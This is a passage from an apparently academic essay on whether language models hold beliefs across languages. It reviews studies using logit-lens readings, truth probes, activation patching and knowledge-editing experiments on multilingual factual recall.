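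Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. The second offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. The third said that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who puts the probability at 25 per cent should say yes to all three. The bet is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average. If it gained only two points, it would be worth −0.25, and the same person should refuse it.

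Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. The chance of a "yes" to decision prompt j depends on z as follows:

log-odds of "yes" = α(j) + β(j) × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)) and β(j) is positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They fitted α and β once for each prompt, so only z could vary from case to case. For the most capable models, z accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in responses that the researchers had held back. Adding a second number for each case brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of responses.

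A crowd could pass part of this test. If most of the writers in the training text would worry more about one patient than another, the rate of "yes" would rise with the crowd's average opinion. But writers would draw the line in different places, so the rate would rise gradually. The strongest models came closer to switching from "no" to "yes" at one value of z, and that value was usually close to the threshold in the prompt. Weaker models did this less. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't described as a bet.

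Even so, a model can reach different degrees of belief on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. It may therefore sometimes be more useful to ascribe a belief to a model in a particular conversation than to the model in general.

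### The same test in two languages

Smolin and Wilder did not vary the language. To do so, researchers would also need different cases, because a kidney patient's details are in the prompt, whereas model A has to recall the capital of Australia. They could take several hundred statements such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", some true and some false, and put all 16 requests about each one in English and in Swahili. They would then estimate z in two ways, from the English responses and from some of the Swahili ones, and see which estimate better predicted the remaining Swahili responses. For statements on which the model's answers diverge, we might expect these results:

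| What the model has | Prediction from other Swahili responses | Prediction from English responses |
|---|---|---|
| One belief, expressed unreliably in Swahili | Weak | Better |
| A separate belief for each language | Good | Poor |
| No belief that guides its Swahili responses | Near chance | Near chance |

In the first case, English would predict better because the English responses are a clearer sign of the same z. But if the Swahili question always triggered the association between Australia and Sydney, the model might consistently bet on Sydney in Swahili and give it a high probability. The results would then look like the second row even if the model had stored only the fact about Canberra, so behaviour alone could not distinguish the two possibilities.

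### Belief and quasi-belief

A sceptic could accept a good result in either language and still deny that the model believes anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A program that calculated kidney risk and applied a decision rule would also pass their medical test. Interpretationists can reply that a system has beliefs if we can predict it well by treating it as a rational believer, and that nothing more is required. They can accept that a model learned from writers who disagreed, since people also learn from parents, teachers and newspapers that disagree. The kidney program is a poor candidate for belief because it does only one thing, and describing it as a believer adds nothing to its formula. A capable model answers questions on almost any subject, and nobody has a simple formula for predicting its answers.

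In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief" for those who don't want to settle this. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists would call this belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether it is, so sceptics can use the term too. The term doesn't imply a second-rate kind of belief, though people could easily take it that way. Schwitzgebel's belief* serves a similar purpose, but he introduced it specifically to leave out consciousness.

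Chalmers thinks we can ascribe many quasi-beliefs to a model that behaves inconsistently, provided its behaviour has a consistent core, even if it lacks quasi-beliefs on subjects where it is too inconsistent. Model A could therefore have a quasi-belief about the capital of France if it names Paris reliably in every language. About Australia, we could say that it has either a single quasi-belief (which questions in Swahili often fail to bring out), a different quasi-belief in each language, or none. A sceptic and an interpretationist can use the term to discuss which of these is right, but the term doesn't settle the question.

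## Whether the right answer is present inside when the wrong one comes out

If model A has one belief about Australia's capital, the fact that it is Canberra should be somewhere inside the model even when it answers "Sydney" in Swahili. If it has a separate Swahili belief, "Sydney" should be the top candidate as soon as the model retrieves an answer. Researchers have tried to find out which happens in real models, mostly by reading hidden states with the logit lens and probes.

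In one sense, the right answer is always present. When A answers straight away in Swahili, "Canberra" has a probability of about 0.30, whichever city the program then draws. But we want to know whether Canberra ranks above Sydney at an earlier layer and below it at a later one.

### From "Ottawa" to "Toronto"

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compiled 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations such as a country's capital or a person's religion. Each prompt asks a question and ends with "The answer is:". They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. English made up about 90 per cent of LLaMA2's training text and 31 per cent of BLOOM's.

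The logit lens ranks the vocabulary by score at every layer, which shows where the correct answer stands, both in the language of the question and in English. When LLaMA2 answered correctly, both versions began to rise in the ranking around layer 12. At layer 28 of 32, the English version began to fall, while the version in the language of the question kept rising. In BLOOM, the same two changes happened at layers 15 and 19.

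Wang and colleagues also compared the hidden states that a question produced in two languages and found them most similar in the middle layers. To find out what the states had in common, they compared different questions across languages as well. Around layer 9, the states for questions about the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain were still similar, but those for the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain no longer were. From layer 12 in LLaMA2, the states for the two capital questions diverged too, while those for the same question in two languages stayed similar until layer 28. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models first identify which relation the question is about, then retrieve the answer, and finally put it into the language of the question.

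They then examined questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. On average, the correct answer climbed in the middle layers here too, but a wrong answer overtook it in the last layers. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the English word "Ottawa" led in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. A Chinese question about the capital of West Germany and a Spanish one about the capital of the Netherlands went wrong in the same way.

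The Canadian case is very close to model A's, since Toronto, like Sydney, is bigger and more famous than its country's capital. The one-belief view fits this case well, because LLaMA2 seems to have retrieved the right city internally but then output the wrong one.

### Bypassing the last layers

If the last layers introduce the error, skipping them should remove it. Wang and colleagues took the hidden state h(n) at a late layer n and replaced all later processing with a linear function,

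h(N) ≈ W h(n) + b,

where N is the last layer. They estimated W and b once for each language, using 25 questions per relation that the model already answered correctly. The bypass began at layer 30 in LLaMA2 and layer 21 in BLOOM. The table gives average accuracy across languages, in per cent:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 71.5 | 43.2 |
| Bypassing the last layers | 76.1 | 51.7 |
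| Further training on 25 facts per relation | 72.3 | 31.7 |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9 | 28.0 |
| Translating the top logit-lens word from the bypass layer | 13.9 | 15.7 |

The bypass was trained only on questions the model got right, so it is unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. It could have learned which answers are common, and this would help with a relation like "continent" that has few possible answers. Unless it guessed a common answer, a recovered answer must have been in the hidden state at the layer where the bypass began.

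But the bypass removes only a small part of the error. It lowers LLaMA2's error rate from 28.5 to 23.9 per cent, a drop of about a sixth, and BLOOM's by about a seventh. Some of the remaining errors probably concern facts that the models didn't learn in any language, and no repair to the last layers would fix those.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence against the one-belief view than it looks. If the right English word had ranked first just before the bypass, translating it should have worked well. But in LLaMA2, English words are already falling in rank by layer 30, and the top token may be only a fragment of a name.

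Both models are also old and small. LLaMA2 dates from 2023, and BLOOM-560M has only about half a billion parameters. Newer models may go wrong at different stages, or less often.

### Which steps the languages share

The logit lens only reads hidden states. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to change them in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* They ran a model on one prompt, copied the last token's hidden state at some layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a different prompt. The model's answer to the second prompt indicates what the copied state contained.

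Suppose the copied state comes from "The capital of France is" and the model is processing "The language spoken in Germany is". The model should answer "Berlin" if the state contains only the relation, and "Paris" if it already contains the answer. Fierro and colleagues found that states from the middle layers led to answers like "Berlin", and states from later layers to answers like "Paris".

Fierro and colleagues then copied states between languages. In two of their three models, XGLM and EuroLLM, when they copied a state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish sentence about the official language of France, the model often answered "París", in Spanish. The state had carried over the relation but not the language. States from somewhat later layers carried the language too. When copied into a Spanish sentence about Germany's capital, they produced the English spelling "Berlin" instead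 of the Spanish "Berlín". The researchers conclude that these models represent the subject and the relation in largely the same way in every language, but that retrieving the answer depends on the language.

This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' account on a point that matters for model A. In the models Fierro and colleagues studied, information about the language arrived just before the answer, and there was no clear stage at which the model had retrieved an answer but not yet translated it. Perhaps only models trained mainly on English, like LLaMA2, retrieve "Ottawa" first and then translate it.

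Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the models got right. They also dropped languages with too few of these, such as Japanese for EuroLLM, which got 42 facts right in Japanese and 2,332 in English. Their results therefore describe successful recall and don't show which step goes wrong when recall fails.

### Errors that begin earlier

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines failures in Llama-3.2-3B, using 477 facts in English and five other languages. The model answered correctly in the language of the question only 21.3 per cent of the time. In 21.7 per cent of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first in the logit lens around layer 21, but the model failed to translate it into that language. In the other 78.3 per cent, the correct English answer never ranked first.

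Most errors therefore seem to begin before the last layers, but Lu and colleagues' 78 per cent covers every error, including any on facts that a small model may never have learned. Wang and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer in English. Lu and colleagues' figure would be more useful if it were limited to such questions.

Lu and colleagues also tried to repair both kinds of failure by adding fixed vectors, or lists of numbers, to the model's hidden states. To repair the conversion, they took the average hidden state when the model was translating a word, subtracted the average when it was recalling a fact, and added the difference at layer 21. In cases where the model had the right English answer midway, this raised the share of correct final answers from 39.6 to 67.7 per cent. To improve retrieval, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that began with five solved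 examples and added the result at layer 3. Using both vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by nearly 38 in the weakest language.

The vectors are averages over many relations and languages, so they are very unlikely to contain the answer to a particular question. The model must already have had what it needed for most of the answers it recovered. This is good evidence of access failure, but some of the failures may not have been failures to reach a fact. Solved examples also show a model what sort of answer the prompt calls for, which a small model may not have worked out from a Japanese sentence. Putting the five examples in the prompt worked better than using the vectors.

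Some failures seem to begin with the subject's name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that adding the English name to the question, so that a Japanese question about France contains "フランス (France)", improved both accuracy and agreement between languages. This could not help model A, because "Australia" is the same in Swahili and English.

### Newer and larger models

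Researchers can trace hidden states only in models whose weights they can get, and most of this work is still on small models. But results from newer models suggest that these models have answers they don't always give. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions in twelve languages, rewarding correct answers and adding a bonus when all twelve were correct. They then tested it on Wang and colleagues' question set, after removing facts that overlapped with the training questions. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points in languages the model had trained on and by 8.2 in languages it had not.

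A model can't learn one set of facts by training on another, so it probably had many of these answers already. But some of the gain might come from answering in the expected language. Von Rad and colleagues explicitly trained their model to answer in the language of the question, and a model that knows the answer but gives it in English may be marked wrong.

Manev sampled answers from four recent models, including Llama 4 Maverick, in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026). Answers varied least between languages for capitals and most for occupations, where several answers may be correct. Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. A steering vector built from some subjects usually moved the English answers on other subjects in the intended direction. Telling the model to take the perspective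 of someone from the relevant country worked more reliably.

Manev calls the inconsistency "at least partly a selection problem", meaning that the model has several answers available and the language affects which one it gives. This supports the one-belief view less than it may seem to. "Canberra" may be available inside A when it answers in Swahili, but "Sydney" may be just as available when it answers in English. If both are always present, finding one of them does not tell us which the model believes.

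Larger models still give inconsistent answers across languages. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) argues that as models have grown, the inconsistency has moved to harder questions and rarer facts. If so, we might have to ask a current model about a provincial town's twin cities, instead of Canada's capital, to find it.

### What a word in a middle layer is worth

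The curves that show correct answers climbing the ranking are averages, which can hide what happens to individual facts. Suppose the correct answers to ten questions all start at rank 20,000, and in the middle layers five reach rank 1 while the other five reach rank 2,000. The average rank falls to about 1,000, which looks like successful retrieval, but for half the questions about 2,000 tokens still score higher than the correct answer.

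The logit lens also scores single tokens, and a single token may not identify an answer. When Wang and colleagues asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM's answer was South America instead of Antarctica. The Chinese names of the two continents begin with the same token. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on whole answers, but a rank based on the first token would not distinguish the two.

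A more serious problem is that English words may become more probable in the middle layers whatever the question. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured the total probability that the logit lens gave to English function words, such as "the", when the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk. It rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to about 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to about 3 per cent by layer 33. The paper interprets the rise as a default towards English and other widely used languages in the Latin alphabet.

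A default of this kind would raise both "Ottawa" and "Toronto". Wang and colleagues' average curves include the English form of the correct answer but not of the wrong one, so they can't show whether the model favoured the right city or English city names in general. The Canada example is better evidence, because "Ottawa" ranked first there.

Even so, "Ottawa" might lead because it is strongly associated with Canada, rather than because the model has retrieved it as the capital. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes rely on how often words occur together, and that this involves different mechanisms from recall. One way to check would be to ask LLaMA2 in Chinese for Canada's largest city. If "Ottawa" led in the middle layers again, it would be only an association. If "Toronto" led, the model would be distinguishing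 between the two relations, which it would have to do to have a belief about each.

The logit lens can also miss an answer that is present. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found many Chinese tokens in the layers of Qwen-3, and mostly Japanese ones from the early layers of another model, CAT-Thinking. A researcher who looked only for the English word could wrongly conclude that such a model had not retrieved the answer. The paper treats logit-lens readings as "suggestive rather than causal evidence", which seems right given that both kinds of mistake are possible.

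### Probes that cross languages

A probe doesn't depend on finding a particular word. If researchers train one to tell true statements from false ones in English and it also works in Swahili, the model must represent something about truth in a similar way in both languages.

The early work did not directly test whether the right answer is present inside a model when it gives a wrong one. In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe for each of 16 languages, using statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France". With Gemma-7B, the probes were 99 per cent accurate in English, German and French, 76 per cent in Hindi and 54 per cent in Oriya. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. In another test, on hotel reviews, the directions the probes learned for English were fairly similar to those for other widely used languages,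 but not to those for languages such as Tamil.

A probe that doesn't work in the language it was trained on has no meaningful direction to compare, so a failed Tamil probe doesn't show that the model represents things differently in Tamil. Rahbar (2026) demonstrated this problem in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, using probes for grammatical errors in 17 languages. The probes transferred less well between more distant languages. But in four languages, which were among the most distant, the probe did no better than guessing on the language it was trained on. Leaving out those four halved the variation that distance could explain, but it also narrowed the range of distances, so Rahbar could not tell how much of the original pattern came from bad probes.

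In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained in one language work in others. They trained each probe in one of eight languages to detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", and tested it in all eight. In the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where transfer worked best, an English probe was 89 per cent accurate in English and 79 per cent in Khmer. A linear adjustment for the difference between the two languages nearly closed such gaps, and the general pattern held in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

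This supports the idea that the languages share a format, but the model could still represent different facts as true in each language. In model A, the signal for "true" might look the same in both languages but attach to Canberra in English and Sydney in Swahili. A high overall score wouldn't rule this out. Suppose an English probe, tested in Swahili, is right on 95 per cent of the 900 facts where A's answers agree across the two languages, but only 40 per cent of the 100 where they diverge. Its overall accuracy in Swahili would be 89.5 per cent, even though it fails on most of the divergent facts. Researchers should report the score for those facts separately.

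### How much a probe score shows

Some of what a probe detects may be obvious from the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor, which is how well a classifier can do from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do from the whole input. The probe's contribution is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

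Garg applied this to well-known truth probes. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, the floor was already 97 to 99 per cent, so the probes could add almost nothing. But probes trained on these statements also classified Spanish–English translations with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 49 per cent for a classifier given only the text. With a ceiling of 100, the probes achieved (97 − 49)/(100 − 49), or 94 per cent, of the possible improvement over the floor.

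Tests across languages also depend on the floor, the accuracy a classifier can reach from the text alone. Xiao and colleagues' English probe scored 79 per cent in Khmer. If a text classifier scored 50 per cent there, the probe would have achieved 58 per cent of the possible improvement over that score. If the classifier scored 65, the figure would be 40 per cent. Khmer has its own script, so a text classifier trained on English would probably score poorly. A high floor is more likely in Swahili, where "Canberra" and "Sydney" are spelled as in English. A classifier could learn from the English statements that those containing "Canberra" tend to be true, and score well in Swahili without detecting any knowledge in the model.

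Negation can also make a probe fail, as Herrmann and Levinstein found, but perhaps mainly in the early layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they labeled almost all negated versions incorrectly. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well, so those layers are a better place to look for what a model represents as true.

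### What a causal test adds

A signal that researchers can read inside a model need not affect its answer, and Xiao and colleagues argue that models underuse such signals. When they hinted that a question might have a false premise, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on such questions in Vietnamese rose from 20 to 44 per cent. But they tested the hint only on questions whose premises were false, so a model that had become more likely to reject any premise, true or false, would also have improved.

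A better test would be to alter the signal itself and see whether the answer changes. Any large disturbance may alter an answer, so the test needs a random change of the same size as a control. Even a successful result is not enough by itself. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several probes for accuracy, generalisation and causal effect, and found one whose direction affected the models' answers even though the probe failed on accuracy and generalisation.

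Activation patching could settle much of the question about model A. Researchers would ask A in Swahili for the capital of Australia, copy the last token's hidden state from a middle layer, and insert it while A was processing the English question "What is the capital of Canada?" There are three likely results:

| Model A answers | The copied state contained |
|---|---|
| Canberra | The right answer, which later layers usually lose in Swahili |
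| Sydney | The wrong answer already |
| Ottawa | The request for a capital, but no answer yet |

The English question has to be about another country. If it were about Australia, A could retrieve "Canberra" from the English words, and the result would not be evidence about the Swahili state. Researchers would also need to repeat the test at each layer, and to start with capitals that A gets right in Swahili to check that the method works.

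If "Canberra" came out at one layer and "Sydney" at a later one, the right answer would have been present in a form the model could use, and the Swahili processing would have lost it. This would be much stronger evidence than a logit-lens reading. If the results changed directly from "Ottawa" to "Sydney", the model would have retrieved the wrong city in the first place. It might have a separate Swahili belief, or the Swahili question might be a poor cue for the fact about Canberra.

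Even the result that favours the one-belief view would not prove it, because A could have stored the fact about Canberra twice, once from English text and once from Swahili, and then retrieved the Swahili copy but failed to output it.

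## Whether languages share one stored copy of a fact

When a language model names Canberra as Australia's capital in both English and Swahili, it may be using one stored copy of the fact or two. Two separate copies would agree if the English and Swahili texts the model learned from were both right. To find out, you could edit the stored fact the model uses to answer in English, then ask the question in Swahili. If the Swahili answer also changed, that would suggest the two languages share a copy.

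Researchers can do the same to a language model by editing a fact in one language and then asking about it in the others.

### Agreement and carry-over

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, ran this test on four models with 7 billion parameters: BLOOM, which covers many languages, Qwen, which is mainly Chinese and English, and Llama 2 and Mistral, which are mainly English. They collected about 35,000 facts, such as the city where Bach was born, and wrote three phrasings for each kind of fact in 13 languages. They then compared two measures for each pair of languages:

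C = (facts the model knows in both languages) / (facts it knows in the first)

SR = (edits that also take effect in the second language) / (edits that succeed in the first)

C is the chance that a model knows a fact in the second language, given that it knows it in the first. If a model knows 200 facts in English and 120 of them in Swahili too, C is 0.6. SR is the chance that an edit that succeeds in the first language also changes the answer in the second. If 190 English edits succeed and 38 of them also change the Swahili answer, SR is 0.2.

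For each language, the researchers took 500 facts that the model knew and replaced each answer with a plausible false one. They counted an edit as carrying over only if the model gave the same false answer in the words of the other language. They used three editing methods: ROME, which changes the weights of one layer; MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers; and further training on a sentence that states the new answer. The results of the three methods correlated strongly (0.87). The figures below come from MEMIT.

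For BLOOM, starting from English, the results in per cent include:

| Language of the question | English | French | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact, if it knows it in English (C) | 81 | 53 | 17 | 28 | 23 |
| Gives the new answer after an English edit (SR) | 82 | 42 | 28 | 5 | 2 |

The English column averages over the three phrasings, so it shows how far both measures fall short of 100 even within one language. Edits made in English often carried over to French but almost never to Arabic, although BLOOM also got 23 per cent of its English facts right in Arabic. Across all pairs of languages with different scripts, BLOOM averaged 36 per cent agreement and 8.4 per cent carry-over, both the highest of the four models.

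These two averages aren't directly comparable, because SR also counts edits to facts that the model didn't know in the second language, where there may have been no second copy to change. But we can get a rough ceiling by assuming that every edit that carried over concerned a fact the model knew in both languages. For BLOOM, those edits would make up 8.4/36, or 23 per cent, of the facts it knew in both. For Mistral, among languages that share a script, the ceiling is 37.6/54.7, or 69 per cent, not far below the rate for BLOOM's edits within English. So sharing looks common within a script and rare across scripts.

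Edits can carry over better between languages that agree less. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian agreed less with one another than with languages written in the Latin alphabet, but edits carried over better among the three.

Ifergan and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy the models could gain if every fact available in one language were available in all of them. On average, a model got 42.5 per cent of the facts right in at least one language, 27.6 per cent in its best language and 11.8 per cent across all 13. Full sharing would therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about 54 per cent. The abstracts of the 2024 and published versions both give "up to 150%", but the body of each gives 53 per cent. The figure in the abstracts seems to come from confusing 150 per cent of a number with 150 per cent more. Even 54 per cent is probably too high. A model was credited with a fact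 in a language if it got any of the three phrasings right, so with 13 languages it had up to 39 chances at each fact, and some of its correct answers must have been guesses.

### Do facts sit in silos?

Aggarwal and colleagues saw the failures to recall Rashed Al Shashai's home country as a sign that models often store facts in "language-specific silos". They asked 14 models roughly 800 questions in each of 13 languages, and each question had a country as its answer. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4 per cent of the time when the question was in that country's language, and 9.9 per cent of the time otherwise. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 10 and 46 per cent.

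Silos would explain this gap, but so would a single store that is easier to reach in some languages. Arabic text probably mentions Saudi artists more often, which could make an Arabic question a better cue for a fact that the model stores only once. Some errors may have nothing to do with storage. When the researchers asked Llama-3-70B in Hindi which country Dijon is in, it answered Brazil, apparently because it mistook the name for part of "Rio de Janeiro". The models also did fairly well in Swahili and Turkish, and Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the Latin alphabet helps knowledge transfer from English, which would mean that the silos are not completely separate. The study looked only at answers, which can't prove whether a model stores one copy of a fact or several.

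### Later editing experiments

Later editing studies mostly find the same barrier. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese first, because translated English test sets contain few of the people and books that matter to Chinese readers. They used MEMIT to edit 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B. After edits in Chinese, the model scored 63 per cent on the new answers when tested in Chinese and 20 per cent when tested in English.

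That 20 per cent is probably roughly what the model scores when an edit has no effect, rather than evidence of carry-over between languages. Another method, PMET, left the English score at 20 per cent whether the edits were in Chinese or in English. The same comparison suggests that English edits had almost no effect in Chinese, although the Chinese score afterwards was 44 per cent.

Hu and colleagues also compared how the edits changed the weights. The Chinese and English changes were almost unrelated in direction (their cosine similarity was at most 0.042, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means none in common). Editing in both languages at once produced nearly the sum of the two separate changes. They conclude that the model stores its knowledge of the two languages in separate subspaces. But MEMIT adds up a contribution from each edit, so we would expect the combined change to be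 close to the sum wherever the model stored the facts.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tested newer models and counted how often an English edit made the new answer more probable than the old one. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits made with AlphaEdit succeeded 97 per cent of the time when tested in English, 90 in German, 59 in Hindi, 58 in Chinese and 54 in Urdu. A model that had no information about the fact in Hindi would presumably give the new answer the higher probability about half the time, so the Hindi, Chinese and Urdu figures may show very little carry-over. The measure is also noisy, since English edits made with another method, ROME, scored higher in German than in English.

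*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025), however, reports that edits made with its own method, LangEdit, can carry over to languages in which nobody made the edit. If carry-over depends on the editing method, an edit's failure to carry over may be due more to the method than to the model.

### What an edit changes

An edit is good evidence about storage only if it changes the stored fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT mostly leave the old fact in place. They looked for a single set of weights in an edited layer that they could switch off to undo many edits. In three models, switching off 5 to 15 per cent of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 68 to 82 per cent of edits that they had not used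 to find the set. The choice of weights couldn't have supplied the original answers for those edits, so the model must still have had them.

In this account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, which draws the attention of later layers away from the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 0.045 before a ROME edit, and the new answer had an average probability of 0.87 afterwards. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) cites a related finding that edits often succeed in layers other than those where the model mainly stores the fact.

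This makes an edit's failure to carry over between languages weaker evidence for separate copies. Suppose A stores one copy of a fact about Canberra, which both languages use, and an English edit overrides it with a stronger signal. If the Swahili question doesn't trigger that signal, A can still retrieve the old fact and answer "Canberra", so the edit fails to carry over even though A has only one copy.

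Whether the signal goes off depends largely on the subject's name. ROME treats a layer as a lookup table. The model computes a list of numbers from the name, which acts as a key, and the edit makes that key return a new value. Verma and colleagues worked out what fraction of the edit's change a question in another language receives:

α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁),

where k₁ and k₂ are the keys in the edited language and the other one, and C (not the measure of agreement above) is a matrix that describes how the model's keys usually vary. If the two keys are identical, α is 1. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average α from English was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. An English edit therefore hardly touches a Hindi question at that layer, wherever the model keeps the fact.

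Mismatched keys are only part of the explanation. When Verma and colleagues trained the model further to bring the keys together, α for Hindi rose to 0.62, but the success rate of ROME's edits in Hindi stayed at about 50 per cent. The change needed for an edit made in Hindi still pointed in a mostly different direction from the change actually made. Separate storage could cause this, but so could the need for a Hindi edit to produce a Hindi word. If retrieving the answer is a language-specific step, as Fierro and colleagues concluded, an edit to that step might not carry over to other languages even if they share the earlier steps. Verma and colleagues say their results don't rule out shared representations.

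Successful carry-over is also ambiguous evidence for a shared copy. "Messi" is spelled the same in English, French and Spanish, so an English edit attached to that name may take effect in all three, even if the model stored the original fact separately for each. This could explain some of the effect of script that Ifergan and colleagues found. It could also explain why BLOOM's English edits carried over to Spanish more often (28 per cent) than BLOOM gave the original facts correctly in Spanish (17 per cent). An older study, *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), also suggests that facts spread between languages mainly through shared vocabulary rather than through deeper, language-independent representations.

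### Teaching a fact in only one language

A cleaner test is to teach a model a fact in only one language, so that it can't have learned a second copy from another. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* with very small models of about 2 million parameters. They trained the models on thousands of invented facts about when and where people were born and died. Some facts appeared in two artificial languages and the rest in only one of them. Names, cities and years were written the same way in both, so differences in spelling can't explain a failure to transfer a fact from one language to the other.

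Every model recalled the facts almost perfectly in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. The models that did well in the other language had developed similar internal representations of the same fact in both languages early in training. Across training runs, a measure of this similarity correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

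Representations tended to separate when the model could easily tell the languages apart and when the language was a useful clue to the answer, as when Spanish text mentions more Spanish cities. Adding facts to make each answer equally common in both languages improved transfer, while adding the same facts in a way that increased the imbalance made it worse. A language with its own script is easy to tell from others, which fits the editing results. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, so whether languages share a fact can depend on the kind of fact.

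### Editing model A

Suppose researchers edit model A in English so that it names Perth as the capital of Australia, and then ask the Swahili question a hundred times. These are three invented results:

| Swahili answers | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 30 | 55 | 15 | 0 |
| Only "Canberra" gives way | 3 | 55 | 15 | 27 |
| Nothing changes | 30 | 55 | 15 | 0 |
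| Nearly everything gives way | 2 | 6 | 2 | 90 |

If "Perth" replaced only the "Canberra" answers, A's correct answers in Swahili would seem to depend on the same stored state as its English ones. By Davies's standard for tacit knowledge, this would be a single piece of knowledge, and the "Sydney" answers would have some other source. If nothing changed, A might have a separate Swahili copy, or the Swahili question might not trigger the edit. If "Perth" replaced almost every answer, the edit would probably have overridden whatever A used before, and we would learn little about it.

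The last result is a real risk because "Australia" is the same word in both languages. Researchers should repeat the test with a country whose name differs, such as Egypt (*Misri* in Swahili), and ask related questions. If A answers that Perth is the capital but that a visitor to the capital will be in Canberra, the edit has changed an answer without changing what A believes.

### What partial spread means for each view

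A defender of the one-belief view can point out that edits carry over between languages that share a script nearly as well as agreement between those languages allows. Carry-over across scripts is harder for this view to explain. The editing methods may be partly to blame, but Blum and colleagues found separate representations without editing anything, though in tiny models.

On the separate-belief view, a correction made in one language should not carry over to others. Corrections don't carry over between English and Arabic, but they often do between English and French. If a model has separate bodies of belief, English and French may share one, and the beliefs may be divided by script instead of by language. Swahili, which uses the Latin script, would then share its beliefs with English and be a poor language in which to look for separate ones. A model might also share some facts across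 languages but not others, so each view could be right about different facts.

The view that A is an in-between believer is compatible with A either changing or keeping its Swahili answer after an English correction, since either result is one more entry in A's table of dispositions. A sceptic who compares a model to a book has more to explain, because correcting one page of a book never changes another, while an English edit to BLOOM changes its French answer about two times in five.

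## Whether wrong answers are settled or scattered

If model A has a separate Swahili belief, its wrong answer should be stable. If it has one belief for both languages but only a weak hold on it in Swahili, its answers should scatter, and the right one should still be the most common. Researchers can check this without access to a model's weights by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

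### Two patterns of error

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a formal model of these two patterns in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. In their terms, the source language is the one in which a language model mainly learned a fact, and a target language is any other language used to ask about it. Response variance is how widely the answers scatter when someone asks the same question many times.

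In the formal model, each question has a list of scores, z, with one score for every possible answer. In the source language, the probabilities of the answers are

softmax(aₛ z),

where softmax is the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, and aₛ is a positive number. The larger it is, the more the top-scoring answer dominates. In a target language, one of two things happens:

- The probabilities are softmax(aₜ z), where aₜ is smaller than aₛ. The favourite answer is still the same, but the answers scatter more.
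- The probabilities are softmax(aₜ z′), where z′ is a different list of scores with a different favourite.

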